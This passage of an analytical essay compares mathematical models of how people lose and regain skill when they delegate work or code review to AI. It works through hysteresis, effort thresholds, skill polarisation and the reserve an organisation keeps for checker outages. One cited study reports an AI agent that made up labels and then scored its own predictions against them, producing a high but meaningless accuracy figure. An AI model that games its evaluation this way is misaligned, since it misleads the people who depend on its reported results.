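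| Model | Lowest skill reached | Time to fall there from 0.9 | Time to return to 0.5 | Time to return to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | 0.01 | 53 | 5.6 | 16 |
| Krakauer | 0.07 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Park and colleagues | 0.01 | 150 | 78 | 121 |

She recovers in all three models. In two of them she gets back to 0.9 faster than she fell, and in Krakauer's she takes about as long.

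This is very different from what Park and colleagues report. They write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI, and their supplement gives about 2,000 time units for a return from zero to half of full skill. With delegation at zero, their skill equation becomes

ds/dt = r(s + ε)(1 − s)

and the time from zero to one half is

[ln(0.51/0.50) + ln(1/0.01)] / (1.01 · r), or about 4.6 / r

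At the paper's learning rate of 0.05, this is about 92 time units. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(r · ε), which assumes that a person keeps learning at the slow initial rate, but in the equation each gain in skill speeds up the next. Another part of the paper gives 77.8 units for the same value of ε, close to what the equation yields for a start at 1 percent of full skill. A person who had delegated everything for ten years at the baseline rates would return to half of full skill in less than ten years, whatever length of time a step represents.

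Skill loss is strictly irreversible only if ε is zero and skill is exactly zero. A skill of exactly zero is also irreversible in the model by Huang and Vishnoi. Decay moves skill toward zero but never reaches it. Krakauer uses "irreversibly" to describe a different change, in which the tool rather than the person comes to set the goals.

The equations don't show how quickly real people relearn. In a later paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) write that early studies of AI use do not establish a decline that persists after people lose access to AI. They call irreversible decline an open empirical question. In their model, AI can raise or lower both reasoning and knowledge, depending on the signs the modeller gives to four coefficients.

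If skill returns once people stop delegating, their decision to delegate must be what keeps them dependent. The skill equations in all three models support this. When the share of work delegated is fixed at anything below 100%, skill settles at a single level, whatever the person's history. A second outcome appears only when people delegate more because their skill has fallen.

A reviewer who has regained some skill can easily relapse. Suppose a dependent reviewer in Huang and Vishnoi's model works without AI for 5.6 time units, regains a skill of 0.5, and then returns to an AI with a skill of 0.9. If she leaves more than about 5 percent of her work to the AI, she becomes dependent again, however fast or slowly she adjusts. When κ is 3, the threshold is about 1 percent. She relearned without difficulty, but she is still much less skilled than the AI, so she has a strong incentive to delegate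 again.

In the model by Park and colleagues, peer pressure makes the choice even harder to reverse. Full delegation is stable for every value of q, including zero. If everyone delegated everything, each person would continue because the others do, even if the AI could no longer do the work. Much of the irreversibility in the paper therefore depends on an assumption about imitation that none of its calibrations tested.

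### Where a reviewer's pay would enter

None of these models includes pay. In them, people delegate because the AI performs better, because the tool is available, or because others delegate. To apply the models to a reviewer, we can treat approving a change without reading it as delegating, and checking it carefully as doing the work herself. Her incentives, such as pay, then belong in the equation for delegation.

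Huang and Vishnoi come closest when they add a cost λ to delegating, which could stand for a bonus that the reviewer forgoes by not checking. The bracket in their delegation equation becomes

(1 − s)² − (1 − q)² − λ

and she delegates less only when it is negative. With an AI of skill 0.9, a reviewer with a skill of 0.8 needs a λ of just over 0.03, on a scale where complete failure costs 1. With a skill of 0.2 she needs more than 0.63, about 21 times as much. A bonus that easily keeps a skilled reviewer checking may thus do nothing for the same reviewer after she has lost her skill.

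Their model of a penalty for detected AI use has the same weakness as paying reviewers for accuracy. Detection raises the loss on an AI output from (1 − q)² to 1 − q. Even if the employer detects every case, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the AI approaches perfection.

The model by Huang and Vishnoi also overstates how stable a reviewer's skill is, because its expert stops delegating to any AI that is worse than she is. A reviewer's check comes on top of the AI's work and takes her time. We can represent the time she saves by not checking as a negative λ. If the saving is worth 0.01, full skill is no longer stable once (1 − q)² falls below 0.01, which happens when the AI's skill q exceeds 0.9. This threshold corresponds to the 2.2 percent error rate in the worked model, below which even a fully practised reviewer stopped checking.

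In the model by Park et al., pay would have to outweigh both the AI's lead over a reviewer and her colleagues' example to stop her from delegating more. The baseline gives these two influences equal strength, so a reviewer who is 20 points better than the AI still delegates more and more if her colleagues leave over 20 percent of their reviews unread.

Krakauer's temptation point, the skill level below which people reach for the tool, works much like the effort threshold. The model fixes it at 0.5, but a reviewer's temptation point would depend on the reward and the error rate. For an engineer who reviews an agent's code all day, the tool's availability is 1. With the temptation point at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, she has no skilled state. Lowering the point to 0.4 creates one, with a skill of about 0.96, but the dependent state disappears only when the point is below 0.01.

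If the temptation point is inversely proportional to the reward, as the effort threshold is, a 25 percent raise is enough to keep a skilled engineer from becoming dependent. To restore a dependent engineer's skill, the employer would have to increase the reward more than fiftyfold. These figures depend on illustrative parameters that nobody has measured for reviewers, especially how sharply temptation responds to skill. A dependent engineer could also recover without a raise if her employer took the agent away for long enough, because she has to practise when it is unavailable, regardless of her pay.

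## When falling skill brings effort back

A reviewer with an effort threshold checks less as her skill falls, and the people in the three published models also practise less as theirs falls. But falling skill could just as plausibly increase effort. An engineer who is out of practice still has to deliver software that works, so she may need to work longer hours than before, and those hours are practice. In that case, lost skill tends to come back and there is no trap.

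In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong build a model in which this happens. In its simplest version, a person's skill, her effort and the AI's help add up to a total input. More input gives more output, but with diminishing returns, so beyond a certain total another unit of effort costs her more than it is worth. That total is her target, and she works just enough to reach it:

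effort = target − skill − AI input, or zero if this is negative

Suppose the target is 10 and the AI supplies 5. With a skill of 6, the reviewer has 11, so she makes no effort and her skill starts to fade. When it has dropped to 4, she is one unit short, so she puts in one unit of effort and begins to practise again. At a skill of 2, she would put in three. Her effort comes back even though her pay and the AI haven't changed.

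A better AI weakens this protection. If it supplies 8, she makes no effort until her skill drops below 2, and if it supplies 10, she never makes any.

The result also depends on the assumption that a unit of effort adds the same amount of input whatever the reviewer's skill. This is reasonable for much of the work people produce, since a slow writer can finish a report by staying late, but it is less convincing for review. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a fault when she sees it may gain little from another hour of reading.

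### More AI, less skill

Aouad and colleagues then let people move up and down a ladder of skill levels at random. More effort makes a step up more likely, while the rate of slipping down is always the same. In the long run, as many people climb from each level as slip back to it from the next, so

(share of people at level k + 1) / (share at level k) = λ(eₖ) / μ

Here λ(eₖ) is the rate at which people climb from level k when they make effort eₖ, and μ is the rate at which they slip. More AI help reduces effort, so people climb more slowly, and the long-run share of people at or below any given skill level rises or stays the same.

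An invented example with two skill levels, 4 and 6, shows the effect. People slip from 6 to 4 at a rate of 0.2 a month, or after five months on average. They climb back at a monthly rate of 0.02 plus 0.1 for each unit of effort. Effort costs $1 a unit. Each unit of input yields $1.10 of output up to the target of 10, and 90 cents beyond it.

| AI input | Effort at skill 4 | Share of people at skill 6 | Average output |
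|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 62% | $11.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 52% | $11.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 38% | $11.34 |
| 6 | 0 | 9% | $11.16 |
| 7 | 0 | 9% | $12.06 |

Between 5 and 6, a better AI lowers output overall because fewer skilled people are left to benefit from it, even though it never lowers the output of anyone at a given skill. The paper compares this with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

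Whether output falls depends on a comparison that the paper calls the semi-elasticity gap. It looks at the point where the less skilled worker is about to stop making an effort, which is an AI input of 6 in the example. As the AI input rises from 5.9 to 6, her rate of climbing drops from 0.03 to 0.02, a fall of a third. The same improvement increases the skilled worker's lead over the target from 1.9 to 2.0 units, a rise of about 5 percent. Learning suffers proportionally more than the skilled worker gains, so the gap is positive. For two skill levels, and with skill and AI input simply added together, it is

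Δ = λ′(0)/λ(0) − p′(x₂)/[p(x₂) − p(x*)]

where p is output, x* the target and x₂ the skilled worker's total input. A prime marks the change per extra unit. In the example, Δ is 0.1/0.02 − 0.9/1.8, or 4.5.

For output to fall, people must also lose skill fast enough. With two levels, output falls somewhere only if Δ is positive and μ is greater than λ(0)/Δ times the second fraction. That threshold is about 0.0022 a month here, so output would never fall if people kept their skill for longer than about 37 years on average. For ladders with more levels, Aouad and colleagues prove the result only when skill decays fast enough.

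The fall in the example is less than 2 percent. The paper proves that the fall can be as large as one likes if we choose numbers under which skilled people produce far more than the target.

For oversight, the third column matters more than the fourth. When the AI input reaches 7, output is higher than ever, but only 9 percent of people are at the upper skill level. An employer who tracked only output would think the problem had passed.

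### Why history washes out

In this model, the long-run share of people at the upper skill level depends on the current AI input and not on starting skill or past input, so the lower skill is not hysteresis. Suppose the AI input is 5 in two departments, and everyone starts at skill 6 in the first and at skill 4 in the second. After three months, 61 percent of the first department and 23 percent of the second are at the upper level. After a year the figures are 39 and 37 percent, and both eventually settle at 37.5 percent. If the AI input then rises to 7 for ten years, the share drops to 9 percent, and a year after the input returns to 5 it is back at 37 percent.

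This is because every step up or down the ladder has some chance of happening. Even a person who makes no effort climbs at a rate of 0.02 a month. Everyone therefore reaches every level eventually, and the long-run share of time they spend at each doesn't depend on where they started.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies to any such ladder, whether effort rises or falls with skill. The model could not have produced strict hysteresis under any assumption about effort. The shallow lake would also have a single long-run distribution if random storms could occasionally push it across the basin boundary in either direction, but it might still stay murky for centuries.

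The better argument against a trap is that effort can rise as skill falls. In a model without randomness, skill rises with practice and falls with disuse. If people practise less as they become more skilled, and the loss from disuse doesn't shrink as skill grows, gain and loss can balance at only one level of skill. Reviewers below that level improve and those above it decline, so no threshold separates reviewers who recover from those who stay unskilled.

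### When skill tells people where to work

Effort can rise with skill when the AI is unreliable and skill helps people notice its failures. The earlier example from this paper had one worker who could never recognise a failure and one who always could. In the full model, a worker forms an impression of each output before deciding how much effort to make. This impression is no better than a coin toss at zero skill and becomes more accurate as her skill grows.

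Suppose the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and effort is worthwhile only if the output has at least a 20 percent chance of being a failure. Out of 1,000 outputs, a worker whose impressions are right 60 percent of the time suspects 60 of the 100 failures and 360 of the 900 good outputs. Only one suspicion in seven is correct, so it makes sense for her to ignore them all. A worker who is right 80 percent of the time suspects 80 failures and 180 good outputs. Almost a third of her suspicions are correct, so she acts on them.

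In general, acting on a suspicion pays when accuracy exceeds

(1 − f)c / [(1 − f)c + f(1 − c)]

where f is the AI's failure rate and c is the cost of a unit of effort as a share of what it adds when the AI has failed. In this case the threshold is 69 percent. The table assumes that the target is still 10, that the AI supplies 10 when it works and nothing when it fails, and that accuracy rises steadily from 50 percent at zero skill to 100 percent at a skill of 10.

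| Skill | Accuracy of impressions | Share of outputs she works on | Average effort per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 70% | 34% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 80% | 26% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 90% | 18% | 0.4 |

Effort jumps once a worker is skilled enough to trust her suspicions. It declines as her skill grows further, because she raises fewer false alarms and needs less effort to correct each output.

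With these efforts, people near the bottom of the ladder hardly practise, while those in the middle practise a lot. If they slip at a rate of 0.1 a month and climb at the same rates as before, in the long run 69 percent are at skill 0, 14 percent at 2, 3 percent at 4, 6 percent at 6 and 8 percent at 8. The distribution has peaks at 0 and 8 and a low point at 4, a pattern the paper calls skill polarisation.

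Aouad and colleagues prove exactly when the distribution can have two peaks in a version of the model where output stops rising once skill reaches the target. In the main case, the AI fails too rarely for an unskilled worker to bother (f below c). Two peaks are then possible if workers reach the accuracy threshold at a skill below the target, so their effort can still add something. Two peaks are also possible in a narrower case, where the AI fails more than half the time and accuracy rises quickly enough with skill. In all other cases, the distribution has one peak.

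Even when the condition holds, polarisation depends on the rate of slipping. In the example, two peaks appear only at rates between 0.02 and about 0.22 a month. The paper counts any second peak as polarisation, however small, so the example still qualifies at a rate of 0.2, where fewer than 2 percent of people are in the upper group.

The upper group also depends on the AI failing often enough. If it fails 1 percent of the time instead of 10, acting on a suspicion is worthwhile only for people whose impressions are right more than 96 percent of the time. Nobody on this ladder is that accurate, so everyone stops making an effort and most people end up at the bottom.

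More failures have the opposite effect. Once the AI fails more than one time in five, even a worker with no skill makes an effort on every output. In the worked model, by contrast, the further a reviewer's skill has fallen, the more errors it takes to bring her back. The difference comes from the assumption here that effort can make up for any AI failure, whatever the worker's skill. For a reviewer, the first impression is skimming a change and the effort is reading it carefully. If low skill also makes careful reading less productive, the return to effort rises with skill even more steeply than it does here.

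### How long people stay in each group

Polarisation is not true hysteresis either, because people still move between the groups and the long-run distribution doesn't depend on where they start. But the moves can be very slow. In the five-level example, falling from the top to the bottom takes nearly ten years on average. Climbing from the bottom to the top takes about 51 years, so most people who lost their skill under these conditions would retire before they regained it.

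The climb takes so long because someone who makes no effort usually slips back before reaching the level where effort becomes worthwhile. The first step up takes 50 months on average, and the second takes 300 because of these setbacks. A third step without effort would take 1,550 months. The rates are invented, but they are not extreme compared with those in one of the paper's numerical experiments, where a person who makes no effort climbs at 0.01 and slips at 0.2.

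The same pattern appears in other fields. *Mesoscopic Biochemical Basis of Isogenetic Inheritance and Canalization* (2012) derives a formula for chemical systems in which the average time to switch between two peaks grows exponentially with the barrier between them. *A Hierarchy of Network Models Giving Bistability Under Triadic Closure* (2021) models how networks form links, and the waiting time in its model rises steeply with network size.

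A single long-run distribution is therefore of little use to an employer if reviewers take decades to return to the skilled group, because the effect over a career is much the same as hysteresis. It matters more whether effort rises or falls with skill.

### Do less skilled reviewers check more or less?

Researchers can measure this by comparing people of different skill who review the same AI for the same reward. Those with less skill should check more if people make up for lower skill with effort, and less if a trap is possible.

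The closest evidence comes from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), which observed 20 professionals at a large technology company doing the same task with the same AI agent. They had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up who had left from the same data it then used for its predictions, so its accuracy score was high but meaningless.

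By their own ratings, eight participants were experts in this kind of work and twelve were novices. Four experts gave the agent critical guidance when they reviewed its work, and none of the novices did. Three experts and six novices reviewed the work only superficially. One expert and five novices mainly asked questions, and the remaining novice refused to let the agent build anything. This suggests that scrutiny rises with skill, but half the experts did not examine the work critically either. One of them said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

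The same study casts doubt on whether effort can replace skill in review. One novice admitted that she could not "really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". Another tried to read the output line by line. Both produced notebooks that scored 38 percent for validity, below the novices' average of 50 percent.

The evidence on programmers is less direct. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Feng and colleagues in which junior developers accepted AI code that passed superficial checks, while senior developers kept changes small, tested them and verified them by hand. In the paper's own study of developers in Bangladesh, those who read AI code carefully had accepted fewer bugs, but seniority did not predict how well developers understood the code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) cites research in which novices were more likely to accept AI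 suggestions without understanding them, but notes that most studies in this area looked at either professionals or students and did not compare them directly.

People do not always describe their own checking accurately. Ma and colleagues compared participants' reported involvement with what they did, and found that novices overstated their involvement by about one point on a five-point scale, while experts reported theirs fairly accurately. Surveys that rely on self-reports may therefore understate the difference in involvement between experts and novices.

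Evidence also comes from the same people facing easier and harder problems. In a pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86 percent of participants felt able to verify the answer to a simple problem and 59 percent the answer to a complex one, and checking tended to weaken as the problems became harder. But complex answers also take longer to check, and the extra time may explain the weaker checking just as well as lower ability does.

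*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview-based study, reports that some junior developers were more cautious with AI because mistakes had worse consequences for them. In terms of the effort condition, they had a larger reward for finding an error, which could outweigh their lower chance of finding it. The study therefore doesn't show that low skill itself increases effort.

Two further studies are harder to interpret. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) found that AI-assisted code from inexperienced developers made more work for reviewers. They may have checked less, or checked just as much and missed more. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75 percent of the experienced developers said they read every line of AI code. But the study had no novices to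 compare them with, and the AI was unreliable enough to give anyone a reason to check.

On balance, the evidence suggests that more skilled people check more, as a trap requires. But the evidence is weak, because all but the pilot study compare different people and so don't show what happens to one person's effort when her skill falls. Conscientious people may both become experts and check more carefully, and senior staff often have to answer for errors that juniors don't.

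A better test would randomly assign half of an employer's reviewers to a course in finding faults and the other half to an equally long course on something else. The employer could then measure how well everyone detects faults unaided and record how they handle their ordinary queue. Time per change would be a poor measure by itself, since a less skilled reviewer may need longer for the same check. The share of changes that reviewers read carefully would be more informative, but even that could fall among the best reviewers if they know which changes don't need a careful read. The test should therefore include people with very low skill.

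The size of the effect matters as well as its direction, because the worked model produced no trap when effort responded weakly to skill.

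## Does foresight prevent the loss?

The reviewer in the worked model ignored the practice that each check gave her, which would have made her later checks more valuable.

Suppose she counts that practice too, and that her skill has already fallen to the floor of 10 percent. Starting to check again, and continuing for good, is worthwhile if

(45e − 1)/δ > 40e/(δ + 0.05)

The left side is what she would gain by checking at full skill from now on, and the right side is what she gives up while she relearns. The discount rate δ is how fast future gains lose weight in her decision, and 1/δ is roughly how many months ahead she looks.

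| How far ahead she looks | AI error rate at which she resumes |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% |
| 2 months | 11.6% |
| 10 months | 5.5% |
| 20 months | 4.0% |
| 100 months | 2.6% |

At an error rate of 10 percent, the reviewer's first checks cost her $1 each and bring in only 50 cents. But her skill passes 20 percent in less than three months, and every check after that brings in more than it costs. Even modest foresight makes that investment attractive.

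Even with foresight, the reviewer stops reviewing when the error rate falls below 2.2 percent, unless she expects the errors to return. But if she looks eight years ahead, hysteresis remains only at error rates between 2.2 and 2.6 percent, so most of the hysteresis in the worked model came from her short-sightedness.

Foresight can prevent the loss only if the reviewer expects to keep her job and expects the AI to keep making errors at the same rate. If she thinks a better version will arrive within months, her horizon is short no matter how patient she is.

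### Choosing a path that ends lower

Caosun and Aral study a decision-maker who knows exactly how AI will erode a worker's skill. Their model is about producing work with AI, not reviewing it. In the notation used so far, the worker's output is

y = (1 − p)s + (α + βs − γp)p

The first term is what she produces herself, and the second is what she produces with AI. The gain α is the same whoever uses the AI, while β measures how much its usefulness depends on her skill. Because she hands over the easiest tasks first, γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful. Her skill follows the standard equation with a single speed k for learning and forgetting:

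ds/dt = k[M(1 − p) − s]

The decision-maker chooses p over time to maximise discounted output, the integral of e^(−δt) · y from now on.

The solution is simplest when β is 1, so that the AI adds the same amount for a novice as for an expert. A unit of skill is then worth 1/(δ + k) in future output, and delegating everything would cost kM units of skill per year. It is best to use the AI only if its gain exceeds

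α₀ = kM/(δ + k)

and the best share of work to delegate is (α − α₀)/(2γ), up to a maximum of 1. With a learning rate of 0.3 a year, a discount rate of 0.1 and a full skill of 1, adoption starts at a gain of 0.75. As long as the best share stays below 1, long-run output is lower than it would have been without AI for any gain up to

α₁ = (2δ + k)M/(δ + k)

which is 1.25 here. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss.

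The table shows the middle of that range, where α is 1. It compares a decision-maker with foresight to one who ignores future skill, both for an AI useful for only some of the work (γ = 1) and for one useful for nearly all of it (γ = 0.15).

| Decision | Work left to AI | Output at first | Long-run output | Long-run skill | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
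| γ = 1, future ignored | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 8.8 |
| γ = 1, with foresight | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 10.2 |
| γ = 0.15, future ignored | 100% | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 11.0 |
| γ = 0.15, with foresight | 83% | 1.73 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 11.0 |

With the first AI, foresight saves most of the skill. With the second, it saves very little, because the early gains are so large that a well-informed person gives up five-sixths of the worker's skill to get them. Even with foresight, output under either AI drops below its old level after about seven years. By then the worker has produced enough extra output to make the choice worthwhile at a 10 percent discount rate.

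The loss comes from impatience. One threshold lies below the full skill level of 1 and the other lies the same distance above it, and both approach 1 as the discount rate falls towards zero. Someone who valued the distant future as much as the present would never choose a path with lower long-run output.

An employer might accept 10 percent less output in the long run. But a reviewer with a sixth of her former skill would miss most errors, and output in this model includes no separate penalty for missed errors.

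### When someone else sets the horizon

A worker who makes this choice for herself accepts a later loss in exchange for an earlier gain. But often her manager decides how much work goes to the AI and will have left the role before the loss arrives. Caosun and Aral define the augmentation trap as a case in which the worker's lifetime welfare, discounted at her own rate, is lower than it would have been without AI. A worker who sets her own AI use can't fall into this trap, because she could always have chosen not to use AI.

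Caosun and Aral give an example in which a worker looks ten years ahead and her manager looks three. The AI is somewhat more useful to skilled people (α = 0.8, β = 1.3), and the manager has her use it almost twice as much as she would choose. Solving their equations for a worker who starts at full skill shows how much skill she loses as a result. The last two managers in the table are additions to their example.

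| Who decides | Work left to AI in the long run | Long-run skill | Worth to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| The worker | 14% | 0.86 | 10.25 |
| Manager looking 3 years ahead | 26% | 0.74 | 10.07 |
| Manager looking 2 years ahead | 30% | 0.70 | 9.91 |
| Manager ignoring the future | 48% | 0.52 | 8.74 |

The worker falls into the trap under the two-year manager but not under the three-year manager, who takes away most of her gain from AI yet still leaves her slightly better off than she would be without it.

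Skill can also be worth something to the worker outside her present job, for instance when she looks for another one. Caosun and Aral add this as a value ω per unit of skill, which the firm ignores. With the three-year manager, an ω of about 0.04 is enough to put the worker in the trap. For comparison, a unit of skill produces 1 when she works without AI. A manager who looks as far ahead as the worker does would put her in the trap only if ω exceeded about 0.23.

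The same term could stand for the value of the worker's skill to outsiders, such as people who would be harmed by errors she no longer catches. Then a manager and a worker who agree completely can still choose a level of AI use that harms outsiders more than it benefits the two of them.

### The starting skill at which two plans are equally good

When β is above 1, skilled workers gain most from AI and use it most, so they lose some of their lead and skill levels converge. When β is below 1, the least skilled workers use it most and fall further behind. Caosun and Aral conclude that if this effect is strong enough, experts reach their full potential while novices permanently lose all their skill.

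Their example has a full skill of 5, slow learning (k = 0.1) and an AI that mostly replaces skill (β = 0.3, α = 2.5, γ = 1). They report that workers who start below a skill of about 1.67 end up at zero, but that is the threshold for a decision-maker who gives future skill no weight. At the example's discount rate of 10 percent, never using the AI is worth 25 + 5s to a worker with skill s, and always using it is worth 15 + 1.5s. Never using it is the best plan at every skill level, so foresight prevents the loss in this case.

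If the AI is better (α = 4, with everything else unchanged), the best plan again depends on where the worker starts. Below a skill of about 1.4, she should leave everything to the AI and let her skill decline. Just above 1.4, she should do about two-thirds of the work herself, and more as she improves, until her skill reaches 5.

At the threshold, the two plans are equally good for a worker. If she lets her skill decline, her output is about 3.4 immediately and then falls to 3. If she builds skill, her output is only about 2.3 at first but eventually rises to 5. The less skill she starts with, the longer she takes to reach that higher output.

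Economists call this a Skiba threshold, after A. K. Skiba's *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (1978). In Skiba's model, a country's investment earns rising returns while capital is scarce and falling returns once it is plentiful. A country that starts with enough capital does best to keep investing, but one that starts with too little may do best to run down what it has. Economists later found similar thresholds when working out how much pollution to allow into a shallow lake.

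In the earlier models, a fixed rule moves people away from the basin boundary, in a direction that depends on which side they start. At a Skiba threshold, a person chooses a direction after weighing every possible future. A worker just below the threshold could still become an expert, but she decides that the years of lower output are not worth it. Telling her about skill loss won't change her mind because she has already taken it into account.

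The threshold depends on the decision-maker's patience. In the same example, a decision-maker with a discount rate of 5 percent builds every worker's skill, whatever its starting level. At 20 percent, the threshold is about 2.9, and a decision-maker who ignores the future lets every worker lose her skill. A worker with a skill of 2 would therefore become an expert if she made her own decisions and looked ten years ahead, but would lose all her skill under a manager who looked five years ahead.

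All-or-nothing answers also appear in a simpler setting. *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling* (Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo, 2025) considers a person who sometimes has access to AI and must otherwise do the task alone. For some tasks the best policy is to use AI whenever possible, and for others it is to never use it. Which is better depends on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often AI is available.

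These divisions may be less sharp in practice. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) points out that Caosun and Aral's model is deterministic, so chance never changes a worker's skill. A lucky project could raise a real worker's skill above the threshold, or a long illness could lower it below, and a different plan would then be best for her.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Losing skill may be sensible if an AI will always be available, but an organisation that relies on an automated checker has to consider what happens when it fails. Gan and Gan model an organisation that anticipates such outages and pays for practice and training in advance. It minimises the sum of this cost and the expected harm from missed errors.

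In their model, evidence from different sources adds up. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the share of errors that reviewers detect is

Φ(√E − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and E is the total evidence. E is the sum of 0.25 from basic checks that anyone could do, the reviewers' expertise, and whatever the checker contributes.

Under the formula, a good checker makes human skill less valuable. Without a checker, the first unit of expertise raises detection from 13 to 30 percent. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, the same unit raises detection from 47 to 59 percent. With a strong checker that contributes 16, detection is already 99.1 percent, and the unit adds about a quarter of a percentage point. An organisation with the strong checker therefore has little reason to pay for practice while the checker works.

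Gan and Gan use illustrative costs to calculate the best policy for three checkers. Each checker is out of service a fifth of the time, and expertise that isn't practised declines by 15 percent per period. In the table, each outage begins after the checker has been working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection at start of outage | Detection after ten periods of outage |
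|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker has made no mistake by its own standard. It bears the full harm of every missed error, and it foresees the outages. Over a long history, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, against 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weak checker, and its total costs are lower. It accepts performing badly at the start of rare outages in order to perform very well the rest of the time.

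The organisation is also not trapped, because it begins to rebuild human skill as soon as the outage makes that skill valuable again. After ten periods it is only about 6 percentage points behind the organisation that kept everyone in practice. Those ten periods could still be disastrous if the errors are serious. Gan and Gan derive a separate rule for how much skill to hold in reserve when training takes time to work.

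Average performance is a poor guide if somebody can choose when errors occur. Gan and Gan note that a strategic attacker would wait for the start of an outage, when reviewers at the organisation with the strong checker miss 78.5 percent of errors. They calculate that keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors at any time would raise that organisation's costs by about 15 percent. It would still spend less than either of the other organisations, so it could afford to keep this much skill, but it has no reason to do so unless someone requires it.

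The pattern of outages matters as well as their frequency. If the checker fails at random a fifth of the time, the first unit of expertise is worth the same whether or not the checker is working today. If outages are rare but long, that unit is worth less than half as much while the checker is working as during an outage. A long period without outages therefore gives even a far-sighted organisation a reason to let skill decline.

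The result reverses if a tool makes expertise more useful, for example by showing an expert details that a novice cannot interpret. In Gan and Gan's formula, this can happen only when detection is poor and the limit on false alarms is strict.

### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

Improving an AI's capability can affect workers' skill differently from improving its reliability. Singh and colleagues define capability as how good the AI's output is when it works, and reliability as how often it works. In their model, a firm decides over two periods how much to involve each worker in a task that the AI does better. Involving workers lowers output now but builds skill they can use when the AI fails.

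If workers can't leave, the firm cares about their skill only because the AI can fail. It chooses a target level of skill and involves each worker just enough to reach it. It involves the least skilled workers most, because they learn the most from it and a small rise in their skill adds little to their wages. How capable the AI will become doesn't affect this decision, since human skill is not needed when the AI works. The firm does involve workers less if the AI will become more reliable.

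In the paper's numerical example, a fall of 5 percentage points in the AI's expected failure rate ends the firm's investment in skill, even though the firm foresees the consequences. In the first period, the AI completes 50 percent of its tasks correctly when it works. If the firm expects it to fail 35 percent of the time in the second period, the firm aims for a skill of about 25 percent. It fully involves workers below about 22 percent and lets those above 29 percent lose skill. If the expected failure rate is 30 percent instead, the target drops to about 8 percent, and the firm involves no worker in the range the model covers.

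A firm's incentives change when workers can change jobs. Singh and colleagues assume that competing firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so a firm attracts workers by offering work that improves their skills. This incentive is strongest for skilled workers, because their further improvement is worth more in the labour market and their involvement reduces the firm's output less. Among workers who are less skilled than the AI, involvement can therefore shift from the weakest to the strongest.

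Greater capability now increases involvement, because workers have more to learn. Greater reliability can increase or reduce it. In one example, involvement peaks when the AI fails about half the time.

If workers pay little attention to what a job will teach them, competition leads a firm to invest less in their skill than it would if they could not leave, since a rival may benefit from the training. Two identical firms can end up with opposite policies. In one example, the firm that trains its workers earns 7.465 per worker, while the firm that hires from the same pool without training anyone earns 7.732.

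### What it costs to keep people alert

The firm in that model can order a worker to take part. But someone who reviews AI output can pretend to check it, so a firm that wants to preserve her skill has to pay for effort it can't see. James Siderius, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor combine this problem with skill loss in their working paper *Use it or Slowly Lose it*. According to Singh and colleagues, the paper finds that the most profitable level of pay can both rise and fall as AI improves.

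In the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Shumsky and Taylor explain that, as in the contracting paradox, a better AI makes workers more tempted to pass on its output unread, so the firm must pay more to keep them alert, and its profits can fall. They say this problem arises when the AI is neither predictably bad nor perfect. Inattention then also reduces workers' future skill.

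The best long-run policy depends on the work. For simple, low-value tasks, such as those in some call centres, a firm may rely on AI with minimal oversight. For complex tasks, Shumsky describes a sharp divide between workforces of mostly non-experts who rely on AI and workforces of highly skilled experts who stay fully engaged. A firm that looks ahead can end up with either kind of workforce.

Shumsky also mentions that making skills easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because people think they can catch up later. This is rational. In the worked model, when the error rate is 10 percent, a reviewer whose skill is at the floor needs less than three months of practice before checking is worth her effort, so she has little reason to stay in practice while errors are rare. But her employer has no competent reviewer during those months.

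### Who bears the loss

Several of these decision-makers foresee the loss of skill and choose it anyway. That choice is a sensible trade-off or a failure, depending on who the loss harms.

A self-employed programmer makes an informed trade-off if she stops practising a skill because she values the next seven years more than the twenty after them. If a manager makes the same choice for an employee because his bonus depends on this year's output, the employee may be in the augmentation trap. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to organisations, where the harm extends beyond the period the manager considers, even though the manager is not mistaken.

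Review also affects people who have no part in the decision. When a reviewer misses a fault in medical software, the patient is harmed, and the employer suffers only to the extent that it loses business or pays damages. In an illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation that uses the medium checker and bears the full harm detects 50 percent of errors at the start of an outage, while one that bears 30 percent of the harm detects only 23 percent. Moving from the weak checker to the medium one had already lowered detection from 75 to 50 percent, so in this example bearing only 30 percent of the harm reduces the reserve about as much as the better checker does.

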